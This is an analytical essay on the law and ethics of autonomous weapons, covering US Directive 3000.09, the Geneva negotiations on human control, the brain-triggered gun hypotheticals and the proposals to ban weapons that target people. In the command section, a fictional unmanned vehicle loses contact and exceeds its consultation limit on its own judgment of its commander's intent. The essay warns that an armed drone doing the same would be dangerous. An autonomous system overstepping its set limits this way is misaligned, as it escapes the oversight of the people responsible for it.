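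Commanders remain responsible because they decide to launch. In 2019 the Geneva experts agreed on guiding principles, including that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines." Supporters of the existing law take this to confirm that no accountability gap has opened.

The artillery comparison works because people have already established that everything inside the fence is a lawful target. It is weaker if the weapon has to identify lawful targets itself. An artillery shell may land in the wrong place, but it doesn't classify a man with a rifle as a fighter. A commander using a weapon that makes such classifications needs to know how often it is wrong, and current law does not specify how much she has to know.

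### Where the United States, Russia and Israel differ

All three governments hold that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and oppose a new treaty, but they describe the human role differently. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, sets out the American position. American delegates argue that the law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that fixed standards of control would handicap forces whose enemies ignore such standards. In March 2026, when more than 70 states backed binding language on human control, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care."

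Requiring human control is different from requiring human judgment. A person can exercise judgment when she decides to launch a weapon that she cannot stop afterward, but under a rule requiring control, she might have to be able to stop it.

The US government has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The policy bars vendors from imposing restrictions stricter than the law. The AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it.

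In a 2024 statement that Deveraux quotes, Russian delegates called it inappropriate to introduce the term "meaningful human control" into the talks. They argued that such terms are foreign to law and serve only to politicise the discussion. Russia had accepted in a 2019 working paper for the Geneva experts that human control limits what such weapons do, though it wanted each state to choose the form of control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, which is close to Arkin's argument.

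Russia's 2019 paper defined autonomous weapons as unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out missions with no involvement from an operator. That definition would exclude the American example of a missile that circles and attacks whatever tanks it finds, because the missile is a munition. The Pentagon's definition includes it. Washington and Moscow can therefore agree that existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons while disagreeing about which weapons fall into that category.

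Israeli delegates have argued in Geneva since the mid-2010s that human judgment enters at every stage, from research and programming to legal review and the decision to use a weapon. They have also stressed that autonomy may have humanitarian as well as military advantages. This resembles the American view, but Israel has not published a detailed directive like the American one, so outsiders have no such document to compare with its practice. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so the treaty's duty to review new weapons does not bind it.

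### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate", but it explains in much more detail how officials must test and approve the weapons.

Developers have to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch functions on and off. After a major software change, developers have to test again.

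The directive's definitions treat a weapon whose operator can stop an attack under way as only one type of autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon could also approve a type that nobody can recall after launch. Mako and Al-Thani read the directive more strictly than its definitions support, taking it to mean that people must be able to intervene in and override a system when necessary.

The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before soldiers receive it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve it. At both reviews, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.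 At the second, they also check that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from these reviews. The table applies its wording to some of the equipment already described and to a few possible variations.

| Weapon and use | Status under the directive | Two senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| SMASH sight | Semi-autonomous, because the soldier chooses the target and the computer only times the shot | No |
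| Bullfrog, with an operator approving each target | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Similar gun that selects drones itself under supervision, defending a base or crewed vehicle against a sudden or massed attack | Supervised autonomous | No |
| Same gun selecting people | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone sent to find and attack tanks | Autonomous | Yes |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |
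| Separate software that ranks targets | Outside the directive, if it is not a weapon system | No |

The exemption for supervised defence covers only materiel targets (equipment), not people. A company could not change a setting on Bullfrog to make it select people and still rely on the exemption, because the directive treats the autonomous version of an existing weapon as a new case for review. The status of a gun that fires on a soldier's unconscious brain response is less clear. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to have selected the target, but does not specify whether she must have done so consciously.

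The directive's omission of target-ranking software matters more in current practice. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. The directive would then cover software that now gives soldiers a list of suggested targets.

Early laboratory work and field experiments do not need the senior reviews either, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained to Breaking Defense when the 2023 edition came out. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need." The waiver clause does not mention the sections on testing and legal review, so a waiver would not by itself remove those duties. In another Breaking Defense report, Horowitz stressed that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

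### Whether the Pentagon revised it in 2026

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue an update. By early December there was no public report that it had done so, and the January 2023 edition remained the latest public text. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it, as it did when it changed its targeting doctrine in April, and the June memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

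The memorandum gives some indication of what a revision might contain. The new directive must support "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also requires AI to be "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, and it does not require the Pentagon to keep or remove that phrase in its update.

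### Deveraux's proposals

Deveraux accepts the directive's guidance on developing weapons but finds almost none on when a commander may use them. He points out that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the short document. His monograph, which does not state official policy, proposes four sets of rules.

The first step would be to certify operators through coursework and simulated missions, much as soldiers now qualify to call in fire from other services. A single Army centre, such as the one that runs artillery or aviation training, would be responsible for doctrine on autonomous weapons.

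Deveraux's rules on launch authority would let a division or joint task force control weapons sent deep into enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions use less controversial ones. He warns against reserving the decision for the defense secretary, because that would make an ordinary weapon too hard to use. He would count a lawful plan made by a trained and certified staff as appropriate human judgment.

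Restrictions would depend mostly on the mission. Planners would complete a checklist covering flight paths, the area of attack and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Deveraux considers a rule that would keep autonomous weapons away from people and from wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. He would rather forbid specific actions than limit the weapons to a short list of easy targets, which would make them much less useful.

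Accountability would require commanders to report and investigate attacks on unintended targets. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, so that one unit's mistake could change how others train.

These proposals are practical, and a certified operator with a checklist would probably be more careful than one without. But they rest on a broad idea of control. Deveraux argues that people always control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission and choose where to use it. He wants the Pentagon to define the loop so that no weapon can be outside human control. A landmine would meet that definition, and he cites mines as a precedent for leaving part of a killing to a device. A definition that every weapon meets cannot help anyone decide whether a particular weapon leaves too much to the machine, so people would have to rely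 on his rules on restrictions and authority for that.

Deveraux also sees no technical reason why machines could not learn the typical signs of a fighter, such as carrying a weapon, wearing an enemy uniform or being in an enemy-controlled area. The herder has a rifle and may well live in enemy territory, so two of those three signs would count against him. Deveraux adds that armies do not have to use these weapons against soldiers on foot.

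### Whether "appropriate" sets a minimum

Critics object that an official can call almost any level of human judgment appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Liang notes that the central phrase has lacked a clear definition, and Deveraux, who supports autonomous weapons, makes a similar complaint.

The United States replies that the vagueness is deliberate, because how much human judgment is enough varies with the weapon, the mission, the surroundings and even the function within a single weapon. Mako and Al-Thani give the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city. One fixed rule would be too strict for the counter-drone system or too lax for the munition. Supporters could add that the law of war also relies on flexible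 terms. It requires soldiers to take "feasible" precautions, and lawyers apply that standard even though it sets no numerical threshold.

This is a good reason not to require the same procedure everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a minimum standard. The Senate Armed Services Committee drafted one in June 2026 while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. According to Liang, its bill kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in it and return it to manual control. The system would also have to record how it selected targets. Such a standard has a military drawback, since a drone beyond radio contact might not meet it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked the wider defence bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and that the Senate had not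 advanced it by the autumn.

The comparison with "feasible" is also imperfect. Foreign governments and courts can apply that word to a soldier's conduct, whereas Pentagon officials decide for themselves whether a Pentagon weapon allows appropriate human judgment. Mako and Al-Thani see real advantages in flexibility but warn that human judgment can become a formality under pressure. They cite reports from Gaza that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each person that Lavender, a target-listing system, proposed. Lavender is a different system under different rules, but the American standard sets no minimum review time that would rule out the same practice.

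### Evidence that would count against it

Arkin's claim would fail if weapons that choose their own human targets wrongly attacked more civilians than trained soldiers did in comparable situations. No army is known to have published such a comparison. His claim would also be weaker if armies gave robots the same instructions to fire at the first sign of a threat that they give nervous sentries, because the robots' lack of fear would then save nobody. The argument from speed would be weaker if units that required a person to approve each shot survived about as well as units that didn't.

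The legal argument depends on institutions doing their job. It would be in doubt if investigators repeatedly found unlawful deaths for which every commander had followed procedure and nobody was answerable, or if reviewers approved whatever the services sent them. Outsiders have few ways to check the reviews. Before the 2023 edition of the directive, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop (*Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*) that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. That could mean the services had held back from building such weapons or had found ways to qualify for exemptions. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees realistic testing by two-thirds.

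KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of them designed to identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The survey is also only indirect evidence about how well officials follow Directive 3000.09, because the principles come from a 2021 memo, which the auditors' director, Alissa Czyz, distinguished from a formal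 instruction.

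## The case for requiring meaningful human control by law

People who want the law to set a minimum of human control agree with the governments that oppose one that humanitarian law binds people, not machines. In a 2017 statement that Koecke quotes, the Red Cross argued that the rules on attacks apply to the people who plan, decide on and carry them out, and that those people can comply only if they keep some minimum of control over their weapons.

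The United States and supporters of a control requirement disagree about when a soldier can check that a target is lawful. Suppose she sends a drone into a valley to look for armed men. On the American view, she can meet her duties at launch if she knows the valley and the drone. Supporters of a control requirement answer that she can't verify at launch that a man the drone finds hours later is a lawful target. They say she must either see what the drone has found in time to stop it, or restrict it so tightly that it can find only lawful targets.

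### Tracking reasons and tracing acts

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that took its name from the treaty article on weapon reviews. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of the Geneva talks. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where a soldier takes part in every attack but only presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what she is attacking.

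In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, worked out what "meaningful human control" could mean. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person is responsible for an act if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. A sleepwalker is not responsible for what he breaks, because no reason would have stopped him.

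The theory sets two conditions for weapons. A weapon must track the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when the facts that matter to its users change. People must also be able to trace what it does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands the weapon and her own responsibility for it.

A drone that attacks anyone with a rifle fails the tracking condition in the valley, because its commander wants to stop fighters and spare herders but the drone responds only to the rifle. Tracing can fail even when people take part at every stage. The engineers may know that the software reacts to rifles but not that local herders carry them, while the commander may know about the herders but believe that the software recognises fighters. In that case, no one person knows enough to save the herder.

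Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon, and in principle a drone that nobody was watching could meet both. A soldier who approved every shot might not help to meet either if she misunderstood what the software showed her. Liu and Xu also sum up the principle as humans having the final say over lethal choices, which is stricter than the two conditions.

### Awareness, choice of weapon and control of context

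The philosophical conditions are hard to check because nobody can list every reason a weapon should respond to. In 2022 the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik compared existing accounts of human control and drew a more practical, three-element version from them, which Koecke adopts.

Awareness means that the operator follows the military situation and understands how the weapon works, including the conditions in which it makes mistakes. "Weaponeering", Kwik's second element, is the power to decide whether the weapon suits the situation and to leave it unused if it doesn't. Context control means that after launch the operator can adjust the weapon's limits, such as how many targets it may attack in a given time, and keeps a connection that lets her supervise an attack and abort it.

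Together, the three are supposed to make the weapon predictable, so that an operator who intends to attack only lawful targets can be reasonably certain that it will attack only those. The operator of the drone in the valley first has to learn that it reacts to rifles. She can then keep it away from herders and use it only over open desert that contains nothing but an armoured column. If she does send it over the valley, she needs a video link and enough time to call it off.

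Other comparisons of definitions of meaningful human control have found similar content. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ekelhof in 2019 and Eklund in 2020 identified four shared features. Under these definitions, operators have the training and information to make informed decisions, and the means and time to intervene. Developers test the weapon until its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and a system of accountability covers the weapon from design to decommissioning.

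The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in Additional Protocol I. Koecke treats it as shorthand for the Protocol's existing requirement that a weapon's users be able to apply distinction and proportionality. On that reading, a weapon beyond meaningful human control would fail its legal review under current law. A new rule would still be useful, because each state reviews its own weapons and can reject the interpretation.

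Supporters also want the requirement because it would identify who is accountable for an unlawful attack. One delegation in Geneva defended the words "human control" for this reason, according to a United Nations transcript. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful control.

### Paragraph 36 of the Geneva text

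Governments came closest to agreeing on what human control means in paragraph 36 of the text that the Geneva experts negotiated in 2026. By then the experts had dropped the word "meaningful" in favour of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note.

Bonnie Docherty listed the main components of the draft paragraph in a statement to the experts on 1 September, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

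- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use meets legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- Its users restrict the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of attacks.
- Only a human can change its targets or the limits of its mission.
- People can deactivate or neutralise it.

Under such a rule, the soldier might let the drone circle over one side valley for two hours and attack up to three vehicles. The drone could not move on to the next valley by itself, and someone would have to be able to switch it off. The four components do not require the soldier to look at each target before the drone attacks it.

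The ICRC urged the experts to keep this level of detail and proposed also limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become military targets through how people use them, and they can lose that status. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included this limit, but the July draft left it out.

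The text changed again in the last week. On 3 September the chair circulated a version that reworded the provisions on the human role to balance all sides' arguments, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Delegations discussed them in informal talks that evening. After the experts adopted their report, the chair told a preparatory meeting that it requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with international law in armed conflict and specifies how people are to exercise them, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

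Human Rights Watch had recommended attaching "human" to both judgment and control. The word order in the chair's phrase attaches it only to judgment, so a government could argue that limits built into the software count as control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless read the adopted report as affirming human control.

The removal of "predictability" and "reliability" from the text is probably a greater loss. The ICRC had called testing and predictability essential to making human control meaningful, and Kwik's three elements are meant to produce them. According to the chair, the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement keeps much of what Kwik calls awareness, but an operator may understand that a weapon behaves erratically among civilians and still be unable to foresee whom it will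 hit.

Some governments recorded narrow readings of the text. On the last evening, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgment create no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and "self-protection", within limits that a human has already authorised. That might cover a drone that shoots back at anybody who aims at it. Russian delegates repeated afterwards that human control is important and that each state should choose its form.

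### A gun that fires on the brain's first reaction

Koecke's two hypothetical guns are a good test of the standard because, with both, a human is present throughout and recognises every target. In Mode A the soldier fires by imagining a button press, and in Mode B her brain's automatic response fires the gun before she is aware of it.

Koecke first has to show that a weapon review applies, since reviews cover weapons and means of warfare and the soldier is a person. Koecke argues that the soldier becomes part of a weapon system while remaining a combatant. An enemy who captures an ordinary rifle can fire it at its owner, but one who captures this soldier can't use her gun in the same way, because it works only through commands from her brain. The review therefore covers the soldier, implant, computer, vehicle and gun together.

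Mode A passes because the soldier decides consciously and can apply distinction and proportionality as well as anyone else operating a gun by remote control.

In Mode B, the sight of a man with a rifle may be enough to make the gun fire. The soldier's brain may be good at finding lawful targets, but she can neither foresee nor control whether the gun will fire at any given moment. Koecke doubts that she can apply the principle of distinction this way, and proportionality is even harder to apply.

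The legal scholar Gregor Noll had already argued that nobody could judge proportionality subconsciously. In his view, a soldier must reason it through with herself in words, or nobody is applying the law. Koecke agrees only in part. Soldiers in the heat of combat don't debate with themselves in words either, and a leading commentary on the Protocol describes proportionality as a matter of common sense and good faith. An unconscious estimate might be good enough, but the soldier can't guide, predict or veto it.

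If Noll's argument applied to every shot, much ordinary soldiering would be wrong. It fits planners better, because they weigh civilian harm in words, often with a lawyer beside them. In Mode B, a planner could do some of this beforehand, for example by ruling out any street with a school. But the planner would not know that a child would later walk behind a fighter.

### Testing, speed and the missing veto

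An army might reply that it can test the soldier in a simulator. A computer would record her brain's first responses to a series of scenes, and she would then judge the same scenes with time to think. If the two always or nearly always matched, the army could predict lawful choices from her record, and she would need no veto.

Koecke rejects this because Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. That duty lasts throughout every operation, so an army can't meet it with a test before deployment. The army can also take the obvious precaution of letting the same soldier decide consciously. Koecke maintains that Mode B can at best equal Mode A, so anyone who chooses Mode B accepts an extra risk to civilians in return for speed.

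Koecke gives two reasons why speed couldn't justify the risk. First, if Mode B is unlawful, the enemy is also barred from using it, so neither side falls behind. Second, the pace of battle depends on the weapons that armies choose, so an army can't adopt a faster weapon and then use the faster pace as an excuse.

These replies are weaker than the argument about precaution. An enemy may ignore the ban. Even an enemy who obeys it may have a gun that aims and fires with its own software, which Koecke's reasoning does not rule out, and that gun could act faster than any soldier in Mode A. The point that states bring the faster pace on themselves is fair against a state that starts such a race, but it does little to help a state that has to respond.

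Koecke then applies Kwik's three elements to Mode B. The soldier can have awareness, since simulations can teach her when her first responses are accurate and when they go wrong. She can choose when to use the system, disconnect from it at any time, and adjust its limits, such as the number of people the gun may shoot in a given period. She lacks only the power to abort an attack. Koecke regards this last check, whether the man is fighting or has merely shot a wolf, as the point at which a human applies the law. Because Mode B lacks this check, it fails the review before anyone has used it.

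### Where the reasoning could give way

The weakest part of the argument is Koecke's claim, made without citing any experiment, that a first reaction can never be better than a conscious decision. People also talk themselves into mistakes when they decide consciously, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they reported that a climbing airliner was descending. If trials in realistic scenes showed that first reactions targeted civilians no more often than deliberate choices did, making soldiers decide consciously would not spare anybody, and most of the argument from precaution would fail.

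Such a trial would have to be harder than the simulation just described, which compares the soldier's first reaction with her later opinion of the same picture. If the dead wolf is outside the frame, she will be wrong both times, and the test will record perfect agreement. In Mode A, she can turn the camera and look for the wolf before she fires.

Koecke also concedes that precaution and military necessity may belong to the law on particular attacks rather than to the review of a weapon as such. States could then develop and buy Mode B if they took constant care in using it. An army could limit its approval to use against incoming drones or inside a fenced enemy base, where a hasty reaction would endanger few civilians. Koecke's review assumes a machine gun whose operator has to tell fighters from civilians, and its conclusion is much more convincing for that use.

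The argument doesn't carry over to autonomous weapons either, as Koecke acknowledges. It works against Mode B because the same person could do the same job consciously. But an autonomous gun might in principle recognise targets better than its operator, and then putting her back in charge would not obviously be the safer precaution. Supporters of a control requirement need another reason there. The best one available is Kwik's element of awareness, since an operator who doesn't know how often the gun misidentifies herders cannot predict what it will do to them.

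### Three pieces of equipment under the standard

The standard is easiest to judge on equipment that armies already have or are testing. A fire-control scope does well on nearly every point. The soldier has chosen the man and can stop the shot until the computer releases it. The scope tracks her reason for shooting, which is to hit this man. It doesn't track any reason for stopping, such as his raising his hands, so she has to watch for one herself during the delay before the shot. To meet the standard, an army would have to teach its soldiers how long the delay can last and train them to keep looking at the man instead of the aiming mark.

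A helmet display that marks threats leaves the soldier with all the formal authority she had before. It doesn't engage targets, so the Geneva text would not cover it unless it were part of a weapon that did. But she could still have too little awareness, because a marker over a man's head doesn't show whether the software reacted to his rifle, his clothes or his location, or how often such markers are wrong. A label such as "rifle, no uniform" would give her more information to judge, though she might not have time to read it.

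If the operator of a border sentry gun sees each person on a screen and gives each order to fire, she has control as long as the picture shows her enough to judge. If the gun fires by itself while she watches, Kwik's version of meaningful human control depends on whether she has time to notice a mistake and abort.

Suppose a gun fires automatically at anybody who enters a closed strip at night. Its commander has fixed the place, the hours, the type of target and the number of bursts. Only he can change these limits, and he can switch the gun off from his desk. On a generous reading, this would satisfy all four components of the September draft, yet a herder who followed a stray goat into the strip would be killed without anyone having looked at him. The gun fails Kwik's test because nobody supervises the attack. It might also break the rule of distinction and fail the draft's general demand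 for judgment, but a government that wanted to keep the gun could make a respectable case from the four components.

### The objection that the phrase is too vague

Liu and Xu report that American officials have criticised meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous. Liu and Xu themselves describe it as largely an academic construct with no universally accepted definition. Delegates use different terms to promote different priorities. A commander could not tell from the phrase whether the sentry gun is allowed.

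Part of this objection applies equally to the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," which is no more exact. Supporters of "control" can also defend their phrase as flexible. Both phrases have clear cases. Nobody controls a landmine when it explodes under a child. Mode B fails the test of control even though a human takes part in every shot, which suggests that the concept can settle a case its inventors had not considered.

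The hard cases come from a disagreement between delegations, which more careful drafting would only expose. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" control meant that people could sometimes exercise it indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If they can, limits set in advance are enough, and the automatic sentry gun may meet the requirement. If they can't, somebody has to supervise each attack. A treaty could settle the question either way in one sentence, but delegations have kept vague wording that both camps can accept.

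An agreed list still has some value. A drone that had no off switch or could extend its own mission would violate the September draft, however "control" was defined. An inspector or weapon reviewer could check both points. But a list cannot settle how much an operator has to understand, and people will keep disputing that, as lawyers dispute what is "feasible".

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and at RAND Australia, want to drop the word "control" and speak of "meaningful human command" instead. They argue that "control" conflicts with autonomy and implies that a human manages the machine in detail. Like other advocates of autonomy, they also object that continuous supervision fails under jamming and reduces speed.

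Under mission command, a practice in many Western armies, a commander states her intent, the acceptable risk and the limits, and her subordinates decide how to achieve the goal within them. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. Devitt had earlier, in 2023, described a scheme in which people authorise a machine's actions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients leave instructions for their care.

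Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is unconscious, aircraft can't reach him, and his commander sends him to hospital in an unmanned vehicle. She picks the partly covered route from the three the vehicle offers, tells it to put concealment before speed, and orders it to notify her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

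In the story this is a success, and for an ambulance it probably would be. But the vehicle went past the limit at which it was meant to consult her because it had lost contact and judged that her wider purpose mattered more. An armed drone that did the same might extend its search into the next valley when its radio failed, on the grounds that its commander wanted the fighters dead. The September draft reserved changes to the mission for humans, and the Pentagon's directive would not let the drone do this either. Hepworth and colleagues want guardrails too, and a stricter design could forbid the vehicle to exceed its orders, but that is the rule supporters of human control ask for.

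Mission command also depends on trust between people. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not extend to machines, and they replace it with the commander's confidence in the machine's tested behaviour. But a lieutenant who receives a broad order is himself bound by the law of war, can refuse to fire on a herder and can be tried if he does fire. None of this is true of a drone given the same order. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, and they would hold the military unit as a whole accountable. That makes it harder to find the one informed person whom the tracing condition requires.

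Advocates of meaningful human command are fairest in their criticism of meaningful human control when they target versions that demand constant intervention. They define control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the power to intervene. Kwik's version also counts what a commander does beforehand, when she learns the weapon's weaknesses, decides where to use it and sets its limits, so it already includes most of what they call command. The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat a failed communications link. Under Kwik's version, the operator has then lost part of her control and should have planned for it, perhaps by having the drone turn back, while under meaningful human command the drone may carry on within her intent.

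## The case for banning weapons that select people as targets

Even a gun that fires automatically at anyone who enters a closed strip could satisfy the September draft from Geneva. Some supporters of human control therefore want a stricter rule. They want a treaty to ban weapons that use sensor data to select and attack people, however carefully someone supervises the weapon.

Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), calls for a ban on weapons that select people as targets and complains that the Geneva experts have not addressed the issue. Human Rights Watch, a member of the coalition, argued as early as 2014 that a machine cannot respect the value of a human life. Its latest demand, made with the coalition and Amnesty International before the November review conference, is less specific. It asks for a treaty "prohibiting certain autonomous weapons systems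 and regulating others", without listing which (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Early in 2026, some participants in the Geneva talks also wanted an explicit ban on systems that target people, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The ICRC drafted such a ban in August. The draft would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover weapons whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the description that a weapon compares with its sensor readings, such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature.

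### Why a person is harder to classify than a tank

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal reasoning. Whoever switches on an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops. She can do this only if the targets' legal status is likely to stay the same while the weapon is active. A tank that is a military target when a drone takes off will almost certainly still be one two hours later, but a person's status can change in that time because it depends on what he is doing and why.

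The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. If he wants the weapons for himself, they may not. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. A soldier might not know his motive either, but she can consider other explanations for the theft.

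*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) makes a similar point using the Red Cross's guidance on when a civilian loses protection. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be intended to support one side against the other. A herder who shoots at soldiers to stop them from murdering his family may meet the first two tests but fails the third, so he keeps his protection. A weapon that recognised only the rifle and the shot would treat him as a fighter.

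A fighter who surrenders or suffers a disabling wound also gains protection within seconds. The ICRC warns that deploying large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise this could break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. This leaves room for an unusual exception, such as an attack on a sealed military site with only fighters inside.

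### Spread to police forces and armed groups

Even if armies could find lawful uses for these weapons, others would use them too. The ICRC notes that states and armed groups have acquired, modified and misused other weapons, and it expects criminals and terrorists to take an interest in these. Asaro says governments might want them for tasks such as policing, crowd control, border control and guarding prisoners. In most of these settings, officials may kill only as a last resort.

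A repressive government would have a particular reason to buy weapons that select people as targets. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd sometimes refuse, and a ruler has to take that possibility into account. The ruler would not have to do so with a gun that automatically fires at anyone who crosses a line.

How much a ban would help depends on who makes the weapon. Asaro does not expect a treaty to eliminate these weapons, but he thinks the bans on landmines and cluster munitions made those arms harder to sell at a profit or use without repercussions. A similar ban could deter a company from selling sentry guns to police forces. It would do less to stop an armed group from fitting freely available person-detection software to a cheap drone, though the group could no longer copy or capture weapons that armies had tested for years.

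### Killing without judging the person

Better software would weaken the ICRC's legal argument. Philosophers and lawyers who appeal to human dignity want an argument that would hold even if machines classified people as accurately as soldiers do.

Asaro, a philosopher of technology, founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009 with Noel Sharkey, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann. He argues that whether a machine could make acceptable decisions to kill is a separate question from whether it should make them. He compares killing in war with judging in court. He would reject a program that replaced judges even if it convicted fewer innocent people, because a defendant has a right to question whether a rule fits his case and to appeal to another person's understanding. Similarly, he argues, the law of war requires a soldier to consider the life she may take before she takes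 it. In his view, she can pass that duty to another responsible human but not to a machine, so matching a man to a sensor profile cannot replace her judgement.

The comparison with a court has an obvious weakness, because a fighter in war never gets a hearing and a soldier may shoot him while he sleeps. The most he is owed is that somebody consider whether he is a fighter and whether anything protects him.

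Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reached a similar conclusion from human rights law. Amanda Sharkey (2018) summarises his reasons in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. He argued that a killing is arbitrary if no human has deliberated about it. The victim becomes a mere object to destroy and cannot appeal to anyone's humanity, and the people in whose name the machine kills lose the chance to act as moral beings. *Crimes of Dispassion* develops this last point, arguing that official authorisation and routine wear down the restraint of those who use such weapons.

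Heyns's point about mercy is serious, but a soldier who is free to show mercy is also free to take revenge, which is part of Arkin's case for robots. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, some people living in a war zone might well prefer them. One scholar reported that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow replies, fairly, that people forced to choose between two threats to their lives have not meaningfully consented to either, but their choice still shows which threat they think is worse. Asaro argues more persuasively that if a machine can tell civilians from fighters more reliably than a soldier can, the army should give it to the soldier as an adviser. If she had time to use its advice, she would have the machine's accuracy and still make the decision.

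### Shells also kill strangers

Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to a person must be a response to him as a person. He takes seriously the difficulty that gunners who shell an enemy camp know nothing about the individuals they kill. He considers an officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away. If she can treat the people there as Nagel requires, it is hard to see why a commander who launches an autonomous drone could not, since both have decided to attack people they cannot identify.

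Supporters of a ban can reply that a drone searching a valley for armed men classifies each man it finds as armed or unarmed, which a shell does not do. This difference also affects who dies, because a weapon that targets human shapes will aim at a wounded man, whereas a shell may hit him by chance.

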